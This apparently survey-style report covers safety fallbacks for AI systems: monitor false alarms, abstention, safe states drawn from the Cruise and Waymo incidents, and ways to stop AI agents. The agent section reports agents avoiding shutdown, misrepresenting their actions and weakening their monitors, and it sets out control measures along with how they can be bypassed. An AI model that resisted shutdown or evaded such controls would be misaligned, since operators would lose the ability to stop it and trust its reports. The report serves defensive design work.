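Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 inputs are truly unsafe, and that a monitor catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises

95 + 0.01 × 99,900 = 1,094 alarms

of which 95 are real, or 8.7%. It also misses five unsafe inputs. On a test set with 100 unsafe and 100 safe inputs, the same monitor would raise 96 alarms, 95 of them real, so a balanced test gives a misleading idea of what the staff will experience.

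For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag only about 0.095% of safe inputs, a tenfold improvement. A second check can help if its errors are independent of the monitor's. If it confirms 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 135 alarms remain, 86 of them real. But the number of missed unsafe inputs rises from five to about 14.

People who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss all of them, which is called *alarm fatigue*. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) gives some indirect evidence from clinics that used AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' decisions and rates them green, yellow or red. Clinicians with the tool improved on average, and the share of their visits in which the first rating was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% among clinicians without the tool. But the AI Consult users who most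 often left red ratings unresolved got worse towards the end. The paper suggests that they were generally disengaged, and it does not show that false alarms were the reason. Alerts can also fail because they are poorly designed, and Microsoft's design guidance on fallbacks lists hand-off signals that are unclear, unnoticeable or too late among the common pitfalls.

### Declining to answer

Instead of raising an alarm about an answer, a system can withhold it and pass the case on. This is *abstention*, or *deferral* when the case goes to a particular person or model. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets out the usual definitions. A selector *g*(*x*) equals 1 if the system answers input *x* and 0 if it abstains. *Coverage* is the share of cases answered, and *selective risk* is the average loss on those cases, which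 is simply the error rate if each error counts as 1:

coverage = P(*g*(*x*) = 1)

selective risk = E[loss | *g*(*x*) = 1]

The selector usually compares a confidence score with a threshold. In the table's 1,000 invented cases, the model gets 70 wrong and a human reader working alone gets 60 wrong. The reader does better than the model on the cases where the model is least confident.

| Model answers if its confidence is at least | Coverage | Selective risk | Error rate of model and reader combined |
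|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always) | 100% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| 0.95 | 70% | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 40% | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Never | 0% | – | 6.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the model's error rate by two thirds but raises the combined error rate. Of the 300 extra cases sent to the reader, the model would have got nine wrong, while the reader gets 12 wrong. A developer who reports only selective risk would choose the worse setting.

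*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits a 1970 analysis by Chow with the first optimal rules for weighing errors against the cost of rejecting a case. If the reader who takes the rejected cases can also make mistakes, the system should pass a case on when the model's chance of error exceeds the reader's by more than the cost of a reading divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs 100 times as much as a reading, the model's chance of error has to be more than one percentage point higher than the reader's.

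An overall error rate can also hide which errors remain. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a model classified images of the digestive tract after a shift in image resolution. Its accuracy was 68.3% on all cases and 85.2% on the quarter where it was most certain. Within that quarter, it recognised normal tissue very well but missed 39% of the abnormal cases, so sending patients home because the model was certain would be a serious mistake.

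### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* gives a statistical guarantee without requiring the model to be calibrated. Developers take *n* labelled cases that the model did not train on, and give each a score that is high when the model assigned a low probability to the correct answer. They choose an error rate *α* that they can tolerate, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, as the cut-off. For a new case, the system outputs every answer that scores no higher than the cut-off. With 999 cases and *α* = 5%, the cut-off is the 950th score, and the set of answers includes the correct one with a probability of at least 95%. The system can act on the result if the set contains only "benign", but a person decides if it contains both "benign" and "malignant".

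The 95% is an average over all cases, including those the system passes on. If half the sets contain a single answer and all the errors fall among them, 10% of the single answers are wrong.

Developers can instead control selective risk directly. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) estimates the error rate at each threshold from labelled cases, adds a margin for sampling error, and picks the most permissive threshold that meets the target. In the table above, the model made 11 errors on the 700 cases with a confidence of at least 0.95, which is an error rate of 1.6% with a 95% upper bound of about 2.6%. A hospital that wanted an error rate of at most 2% would have to use a threshold of 0.99, where two errors in 400 cases give an upper bound of about 1.6%.

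Both guarantees require the labelled cases and the new ones to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If every labelled scan came from the old machine, neither guarantee applies to scans from the new one, and the true error rate could be far above 5% even though the calculation still gives 95%.

### When the case goes to a clinician

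The clearest practical benefit so far is less work for radiologists with nearly the same accuracy. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch study of 41,469 breast-screening exams. The researchers used half of the data to set thresholds and half to test them. The model decided alone when it was certain, which covered 38% of exams, and two radiologists read the rest. The combined system detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, against 6.7 for two radiologists reading everything, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, against 23.9. In one exam, the model was certain but missed a cancer that screening had found, which one of the two original radiologists had also missed.

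*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had already read, with and without AI assistance, and pooled the radiologists' readings into one. The model alone was right 92.0% of the time, the pooled radiologists 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI assistance 92.3%. A router that chose between the model and an unassisted radiologist was no more accurate than the model alone, at 92.0%. When the router could also choose a radiologist with AI assistance, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and 38% of cases went to a person.

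A version of that router given only the disease in question also reached 97.5%, and adding image features did not help. The gain seems to come from learning which reader is better at which disease. This is useful, but it would not reveal that the model had failed on a particular image. Readers' performance also changes, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) adjusts the routing for effects such as fatigue, though so far only with simulated experts.

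The mammogram and X-ray studies recombined existing readings. Such studies commonly assume that clinicians who know the AI has abstained decide exactly as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025). Each clinician diagnosed nine patients with acute respiratory failure, three without AI and six with it. One group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the system hid some predictions, most of them wrong, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

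On the conditions where the model was mostly wrong, clinicians were 66% accurate alone, 56% when shown the bad predictions and 64% when the system hid them. Hiding the predictions restored most of the lost accuracy but did not make clinicians more accurate than they were without AI. With predictions hidden, they missed 46% of the diagnoses that were present, against 39% alone, a difference that could be chance, and they missed significantly more treatments. Some may have taken a hidden prediction to mean that the disease was absent, although they had first confirmed that they understood what deferral meant. The researchers also chose which predictions to hide by looking at the model's accuracy on each one. A real monitor would not have that information, so it would hide some good predictions and show some bad ones.

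Showing every prediction can still reduce errors overall if the model is right often enough. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians judged cases before and after seeing a model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 55.2% to 70.0% when the model was right and fell from 38.6% to 29.9% when it was wrong. The model was right in two thirds of the assessments, so overall accuracy rose from about 50% to 57%. But clinicians switched to the wrong answer in 24 of the 102 assessments where they were initially right and the model was wrong.

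In an experiment, radiologists did not improve on average when they saw AI predictions (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Vanderbilt University, 2026) describes an analysis in which hiding unreliable predictions improved combined performance when the model was better than the clinicians. Whether the model is better has to be checked for each hospital, since the same model may be better than one team and worse than another.

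### When a language model declines

Developers can train a language model to decline questions, or they can leave the model alone and have a separate program withhold answers below a confidence threshold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compared the two at equal coverage, because a model can lower its error rate simply by answering less. If the threshold does not change the answers themselves, then

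*r* = *r*₀/*c* − *G*(1 − *c*)/*c*

where *r* is the selective risk, *r*₀ the error rate without abstention, *c* the coverage and *G* the share of withheld answers that were wrong. In the table's 0.95 row, 59 of the 300 withheld answers were wrong, which gives 0.100 − 0.084 = 0.016.

*G* was 84.3% for a leading method of abstention training and 84.6% for the best threshold method, across three open models and three sets of factual questions. The trained models made fewer errors, but only because training had improved their answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models purely for accuracy and added a threshold afterwards. This approach had an average selective risk 1.5 percentage points lower than the leading method, although it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Its practical advantage is that an operator can change the threshold without retraining the model.

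Newer and larger models do not reliably abstain when they should. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Each question had two versions, one with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer in its place, and both included an option to abstain. When the correct answer was present, the models abstained on between 0% and 63% of questions. Removing it raised abstention by only five percentage points on average. The increase was statistically clear for just two models, ChatGPT Astra (from 63.0% to 74.1%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (from 36.1% to 46.9%). Most of the abstention therefore reflected a general tendency to decline to answer. Language models wrote and checked the questions without expert review, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

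Training models to reason may not help them recognize when to abstain from answering. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets in *AbstentionBench*, including questions with false premises or missing information, and found that reasoning training made abstention 24% worse on average. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o, an older model, abstained mainly according to its own confidence and hardly at all according to how hard the question was. A model that abstains this way will still give a wrong answer when it is confident in it.

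Scores for abstention can also make a weak model look better than it is. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. A model can therefore get a low rate by declining nearly every question it would otherwise get wrong, even if it can answer few correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate, 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 67%.

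In these tests of language models, nobody answers the questions that a model declines, so the tests measure only the model's own errors. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) measured the combined result when a small model passed the questions it was least confident about to a larger one, Gemma 4 31B. The small model alone got 1,129 of 1,218 questions right. Passing on 10% of the questions raised the number of correct answers by eight, but passing on 50% lowered it by 61 because the larger model was less accurate on this task.

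## What is the safe state when stopping is also dangerous?

When a monitor detects a problem or a model abstains, the machine still has to do something. It usually stops, but stopping is safe only where standing still does no harm.

### Different machines, different safe states

An industrial robot arm can usually just halt, though this delays the production line. An arm holding a heavy part could sink under the weight if its power were simply cut, so engineers fit brakes that need electricity to stay released, much as Westinghouse's brake needs air. If the arm has pinned someone's hand, halting would keep the hand trapped, so rescuers need a way to release the brakes.

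An aircraft in flight cannot stop. If the autopilot fails, simpler control software or the pilots have to keep flying it, perhaps for an hour, until it can land.

An automated insulin pump adjusts the dose every few minutes using readings from a glucose sensor. If the sensor fails, stopping the insulin could endanger a person with type 1 diabetes within hours, while following false readings could cause an overdose. These pumps commonly return to a dose that the patient and clinician chose beforehand. That dose suits an ordinary day but may be too high after a long run, so the pump also has to alert the patient.

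A chemical plant can stop safely only if its parts shut down in the right order. Suppose two chemicals react in a tank and give off heat. If an operator switches everything off at once, the cooling stops while the chemicals already in the tank keep reacting and heating up. The operator has to close the feed valves first and keep the cooling and the stirrer running until the reaction dies down. The feed valves should therefore be designed to close if they fail, and the cooling pump needs a backup that keeps it running.

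### Safety instrumented systems

Chemical plants use a *safety instrumented system* for emergency shutdowns, with its own sensors, logic and valves, separate from the production software. It *trips*, or starts a shutdown, when a physical measurement such as pressure or temperature crosses a limit. For example, an AI optimiser might raise a reactor's temperature to 180 °C to increase output. If the temperature reaches 200 °C, the safety system closes the feed valves, whatever command the optimiser is giving.

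Many of these systems use three sensors and shut down the plant when at least two readings exceed the limit. If each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a dangerous temperature, and the failures are independent, at least two will miss it about 0.03% of the time. Requiring two readings also prevents one faulty sensor from causing an unnecessary shutdown. But if all three sensors have the same manufacturing defect, the chance of a miss could be close to 1% again.

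This independence lets plant operators try learned controllers at limited risk. In 2022 the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical manufacturer JSR let a reinforcement-learning system control part of a plant for 35 days, with the conventional safety systems still in place.

However, a trip is a last resort, and it does not stop an optimiser from spoiling the product or wearing out equipment while staying within the permitted limits. CISA therefore asks operators to set performance and safety thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation. It also warns that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before staff notice.

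### The minimal risk condition

Many of the places where a car can stop are dangerous. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, uses the term *minimal risk condition* for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The manoeuvre that reaches this condition, often called a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, may be pulling over to the kerb or braking in the lane.

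Despite its name, a minimal risk condition need not carry the lowest available risk, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, has spent four years pressing for the definition to include a minimum level of safety. Under J3016, level 4 systems must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while level 3 systems may rely on a person to take over. According to Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a robotaxi that simply pauses in a busy lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3.

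The robotaxi company Cruise ranked its cars' faults by how much driving ability remained. The table summarizes the ranking from the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

| Degraded state | What the car can still do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive normally, with a minor fault | Finish the shift, then go for service |
| 2 | Drive under stricter limits | Finish the trip, then return for repair |
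| 3 | Drive with reduced performance | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Drive on the secondary system | Slow gradually and stop away from intersections |
| 5 | Stop, with the primary system lost | Brake quickly in the lane |

This is graceful degradation, in which the car makes a simpler stop with each further loss of ability. But the scheme is based only on the car's condition, and where the car should stop also depends on what is around or under it.

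### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with no passengers and no detected fault was crossing an intersection in San Francisco. A pedestrian had entered the crosswalk against the signal, and a human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The times below come from Koopman's reconstruction and from the engineering consultancy Exponent's analysis, which is part of Cruise's filing.

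| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, dragging her |
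| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a degraded state, and the car begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The first failure was in detecting where the car had been hit. The collision software inferred this from the objects it was tracking just before the impact. The pedestrian was then so close that the laser sensors could detect little more than her raised leg, and the software wrongly recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, while a side impact called for a stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software kept looking for somewhere else to stop.

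The choice of safe state was a separate mistake. Cruise's software responded to a collision with any object other than a vehicle as if the object were a pedestrian, so its failure to recognise the pedestrian did not change its response. The design allowed a car that might have hit a person to drive on before anybody had checked where that person was. Better detection might have prevented this dragging, but a rule to stay still until someone had checked would have prevented it even with the same detection error.

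The drawback of such a rule is that a car that stays put blocks the road. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to move cars out of the way quickly. He recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision. In this case the staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over.

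It is less clear whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent's summary concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, but Koopman cites a calculation from the same analysis in which braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented contact. At 18.4 mph and an assumed braking rate of 8 m/s², the car needed about 4.2 m of the available 6.6 m to stop, which left less than 0.3 s for the software and brakes to respond. But a few seconds earlier, while she was crossing its lane, the car had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its model predicted that she would be out of the way in time.

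Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, the company said the new software would have kept the car stationary after the collision. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased operating.

### The power cut of December 2025

Stopping can be safe for one car but dangerous when hundreds of cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog left cars waiting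 in the road.

Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its service was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. In a large outage, requests can arrive faster than remote workers can answer them. Suppose 20 workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request. A single car at a broken signal waits 30 seconds, but if 200 cars send requests together, the last answer arrives after five minutes. By then, the waiting cars have blocked intersections that other cars need.

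City officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Some cars probably stalled more than once, since Waymo had only a little over 800 in the Bay Area (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*). Accounts saying that about 1,600 vehicles stalled are therefore probably wrong.

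The stoppages also hindered emergency services. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

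The plan for the fleet as a whole failed, although each car's caution was defensible and the cars could recognise a dark signal. A fleet needs its own safe state, such as parking away from main roads, and a rule for entering it while the roads are still clear enough. Waymo was still carrying passengers at 4 p.m. and paused its service at 6 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). At 5:46 p.m. the mayor had texted the company's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine.

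Restarting a fleet is also harder than restarting one car. Smith observed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so workers may have to free them in a particular order. He notes that remote help would have been impossible if the power cut had taken down all wireless communication, so remote help is a poor sole fallback for an earthquake.

### What Waymo changed, and what happened next

Waymo gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections with less hesitation. It also revised its emergency procedures and told a city hearing in March 2026 that it could bring in more staff during major incidents. The company has said it employs 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, according to KQED, but its representative at the hearing could not say how many staff it had added for surges. Since July 2026, a California law has required robotaxi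 companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

These changes address the backlog, but with fewer confirmations, remote workers also have fewer chances to catch a car's mistakes. The right number of confirmations depends on how often the workers correct the car, which Waymo does not disclose in its account of the power cut.

*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes how robotaxis idling in holiday traffic in July 2026 ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours. They had reached a safe state but did not have enough charge to leave it. In November, Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm arrived. One car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down before the company paused its Bay Area service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov.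 18, 2026*. Reducing the fleet early was a better response than the previous December's, because fewer cars were on the road to be stranded.

A minimal risk manoeuvre gives no protection if the car does not detect that it needs one. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after further encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). The company then paused freeway driving in all five US areas where it had offered it (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

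None of this shows that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers overall. Waymo reports that its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers do in San Francisco. But that figure covers only crashes, so it would not include the harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late.

### People as the fallback

Remote workers, pilots and plant operators can handle unforeseen situations, but they need time to understand what is happening. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control at 70 mph when there was no emergency. They took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A car at that speed covers about 800 m in 25.7 seconds, so a design that relies on the driver has to keep the car safe for at least that distance. Drivers tend to react faster in emergencies, but a driver who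 grabs the wheel quickly may still not know which way to steer.

A person who rarely does the task may also do it worse. CISA names the loss of manual skill as a risk of AI in industrial plants, but does not measure it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides some early evidence from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in workload or in the patients could explain part of the drop.

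Some skills fade more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, even if they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the mental tasks normally left to automation, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising a failed instrument. A plant drill that only checks whether operators can turn the valves by hand would therefore miss the more likely weakness, that they no longer know the normal settings.

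CISA recommends training operators to check AI output against other sources, including vibration and temperature sensors and their own senses. It also points out that keeping people involved in decisions preserves the training they need in an emergency. Involvement does this only if they make some of the decisions themselves, since approving whatever the AI recommends gives little practice.

### When the AI is suddenly unavailable

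An organisation can lose access to an AI model even when the model is working correctly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Customers that depended on those models faced a 19-day outage that they could not have predicted by monitoring the models' accuracy.

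The withdrawal is a useful planning case, although it is not evidence that any plant or hospital was harmed. Customers could have prepared by testing an older model or a competitor's model on the same work. A second supplier gives only partial protection, because a government can restrict several companies at once. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model that summer at the government's request. For essential work, the fallback has to include a method that needs no advanced model.

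Contracts can reduce the risk of suddenly losing an AI system. CISA advises plant operators to ask vendors whether their AI products can run on site without a continuous connection to the vendor's cloud, and to keep control over when AI features are switched on or off. Running a model on site protects against a broken connection or a vendor's outage, but it would not help if the law prohibited the plant from using the model.

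### Should plants have to prove they can run without AI?

Many organisations have a written plan to "switch to manual" that nobody has tried. One proposal would require chemical plants to show they can operate for 72 hours without AI, within agreed limits on errors. The safety instrumented system would stay on throughout because it does not depend on the AI.

Under the proposal, a plant would list the conditions for turning the AI off, such as corrupted sensor data, oscillations after the AI changes a setting, or an operator's judgement that something is wrong. The operator at the console could then turn it off without a specialist's permission, and the shift supervisor would decide how long to leave it off. The plant would measure how long staff took to stabilise production, how many errors they made, and what share of staff had taken part in a drill. The target for stabilising production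 might be 30 minutes. Afterwards the AI would return only as an adviser, while people kept control and compared its recommendations with their own decisions.

The case for such drills in chemical plants rests mostly on analogy with aviation and medicine, because direct measurements of skill loss in AI-assisted plants are lacking. The 72-hour figure is also somewhat arbitrary. Seventy-two hours would be long enough to cover many technical faults, but the June withdrawal lasted more than six times as long.

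The main objection to live drills is that a plant running without its optimiser may produce less, and inexperienced staff running it by hand may cause the accident that the drill was meant to prevent. The case for each additional drill depends on how much it improves on cheaper preparation. In an invented example, a sudden loss of AI happens once every five years and costs an unprepared plant $2 million. A yearly simulator exercise costs $30,000 and prevents a quarter of that cost, while a yearly 72-hour live drill costs $180,000 and prevents half.

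| Yearly preparation | Cost | Expected saving | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Simulator exercise | $30,000 | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| Live 72-hour drill | $180,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 |

On these figures the live drill pays for itself, but the simulator is the better choice. The answer would differ in a hospital, where a slow return to manual work could lead to deaths and where staff can practise on one ward at a time. A plant that has never run without its AI has little basis for the $2 million estimate, which is a good reason to run one live drill, perhaps on a single unit, before deciding whether to repeat it every year.

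## How can an AI agent be stopped and its actions reversed?

Turning off an *AI agent*, a system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, may not stop the actions it has started. The agent may already have sent a payment, started another program or scheduled a deletion, and other computers can carry out those actions without it. An operator therefore needs a way to stop the actions as well as the agent, and a way to repair any damage already done.

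### Five meanings of "kill switch"

People use "kill switch" for at least five different measures:

- *Ending the process* stops the agent's program on the computer where it runs.
- *Revoking credentials* cancels the passwords, keys and tokens that let the agent into other systems.
- *Cutting network access* leaves the program running but blocks its connections.
- *Cancelling queued work* removes instructions that the agent has issued and other programs have not yet carried out.
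- *Withdrawing the model* makes it unavailable to everyone who uses it, as happened to two Anthropic models in June 2026.

Any of these measures can fail if used alone. Many servers restart a program automatically when it ends, and an agent may have started other agents that keep working after it stops. Six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn that operators cannot always see such chains of delegation, in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026. Revoking a credential works only if the receiving system checks it at every request. The agencies describe a customer-support agent that can still reach sensitive account functions because the system relies on an old "allow" decision. Withdrawing a model also takes it away from customers who had no problem with it, and does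 not affect open-weight copies that people have already downloaded.

### Following a payment

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. At 10:00 the agent misreads an invoice for $4,800 as $48,000 and puts a payment instruction in a queue. Every five minutes a separate program, the sender, collects the instructions in the queue and passes them to the bank. At 10:02 an accountant notices the mistake and ends the agent's process. At 10:05 the sender, which is working normally, uses its own credentials to send the $48,000 payment instruction to the bank.

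| Measure | Agent is preparing the payment | Payment is in the queue | Bank has completed the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the process | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Revoking the agent's credentials | Stops it | Stops it only if the sender checks them again | No effect |
| Cutting the agent's network access | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Cancelling queued work | No effect, since nothing is queued yet | Stops it | No effect |
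| Withdrawing the model | Stops it, unless the model has already issued the command | No effect | No effect |

After 10:05 the company depends on the bank. The bank may be able to cancel a payment dated for the next day. But many instant-payment systems treat a completed transfer as final, so the company would have to ask the supplier to return the money.

The accountant should have paused the queue first, because it was the last point under the company's control. Revoking the agent's credentials would then keep it from paying by another route. Ending the process can come last, after someone has saved the agent's logs for the investigation.

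A sudden stop can also cause a new error. If the agent stops after submitting a payment but before recording it, it may pay the same invoice again when it restarts. Programmers prevent this by giving each payment a unique number and having the system that sends the money ignore any number it has already handled.

### Stopping without the agent's cooperation

The gentlest way to stop an agent is to send it a message asking it to stop. This is worth trying first because a working agent can finish its current step and leave its files in order. But the message may fail if the agent has frozen or if hostile text in a document it read has changed its behaviour. The agent may also avoid a shutdown that would keep it from finishing its task, and the six agencies warn that it may misrepresent its actions to do so. In 2026, AI companies reported several cases of agents exceeding their limits or weakening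 the monitoring on them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called such unsanctioned actions a serious reminder of the risks.

Even a well-behaved agent can lose an instruction. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC warned in interim advice published in August 2026 that important constraints may disappear when software compresses the record of a long task to fit the amount of text the model can process at once. An agent told at the start to ask before deleting anything might no longer have that rule six hours later. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions, but also says operators should not rely on prompts alone.

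The stop control therefore belongs in a component that the agent cannot change. One option is to route all of the agent's requests through a gateway, which adds the necessary credentials without revealing them to the agent. An operator who blocks the agent at the gateway stops its next request, whatever the agent's own software does. This works only if the agent has no other way to reach outside systems, such as by using a password left in a file it can read.

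Credentials that expire quickly can make the stop automatic. Suppose they last five minutes, and a monitor renews them only while the agent's behaviour looks normal. If the monitor crashes, the agent loses its access within five minutes, even if nobody notices the crash. Westinghouse's air brake works on the same principle, since a loss of air pressure applies the brakes. However, a fault in the monitor also stops agents that were working properly. A lifetime of 30 seconds would leave less time for harm but would halt every agent whenever the network failed for a minute.

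### Limits and circuit breakers

Agents can work faster than people can watch them, so operators need to limit the harm an agent can do before anyone reacts. Suppose the company allows its agent ten payments an hour, each of at most $5,000. If the staff take 30 minutes to notice a fault, the agent can still misdirect $50,000, because it can send all ten payments in the first minute. If the counter resets on the hour, the agent can send ten payments at 10:59 and ten more at 11:00, totaling $100,000. The company can prevent this by counting the payments made in the preceding 60 minutes instead.

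The limit should also include payments still in the queue, or the agent could fill the queue before the first payment counts toward the limit. It should apply to all agents combined, because forty agents with a limit of $50,000 an hour each could misdirect $2 million in an hour without any of them exceeding its own limit.

A *circuit breaker* stops requests when it detects a pattern of failures. The company might set one to open when the bank has rejected three of the last 20 payments. In ordinary software, the breaker waits, lets a few test requests through and closes again if they succeed. With an agent, it is safer for a person to reset the breaker, because the agent may respond to a rejection by looking for another way to pay.

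A breaker that counts errors will miss wrong actions that complete without an error. If the agent pays 20 suppliers twice and the bank accepts every payment, the breaker records 40 successes. Comparing each payment with the list of unpaid invoices would catch the first duplicate.

### Checking an action before it happens

A *dry run* shows what a command would change without making the change. For a deletion, the result might be "one database, three backups, 40,000 customer records". This gives a human reviewer a better basis for judgment than the agent's own description, such as "remove unused storage". Dry runs aren't always available, since a bank or an email service may offer no way to test a request. The system may also change between the dry run and the real action, so an approval should apply only to the exact command and state that the reviewer saw.

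Human approval works best when it is reserved for actions that could do serious damage or are hard to reverse. Someone who has to approve 200 harmless actions a day will probably stop reading them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend sorting actions by their likely impact and reversibility. System resets and deletions of critical records would need approval, and a person would have to review any request to delete logs before it went ahead. Designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval, because an agent that misclassifies a deletion as harmless would not request approval.

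With a *staged commit*, an action takes effect in parts or after a delay. An agent that changes prices in an online shop might change 1% of them first, and the rest an hour later if sales look normal. Data marked for deletion might be hidden for a week before being erased, which requires only some storage. The same delay would be much less acceptable for a payment due today.

### Asking other models to check a change

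Fixed rules can block a forbidden command, but many commands are safe in one situation and disastrous in another. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to free disk space. It finds a folder of "active" backups, takes the word to mean backups still being made, and deletes the only copies that could be used to restore the database. The command is valid, and the agent has permission to run it.

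He and Yu's system, built on their own OpenKedge software, prevents the agent from making such changes directly. Instead, the agent submits a proposal with supporting evidence. A panel of two, four or seven language models reviews it, with larger panels for riskier changes. The models have read-only access and different roles, such as security auditor or backup reviewer, and some roles carry a veto. A separate program makes the change only if the panel approves it, and the approval lapses if the state of the system has changed in the meantime.

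The test used 250 safe and 120 unsafe changes to cloud systems, databases and access rights, with five runs of each.

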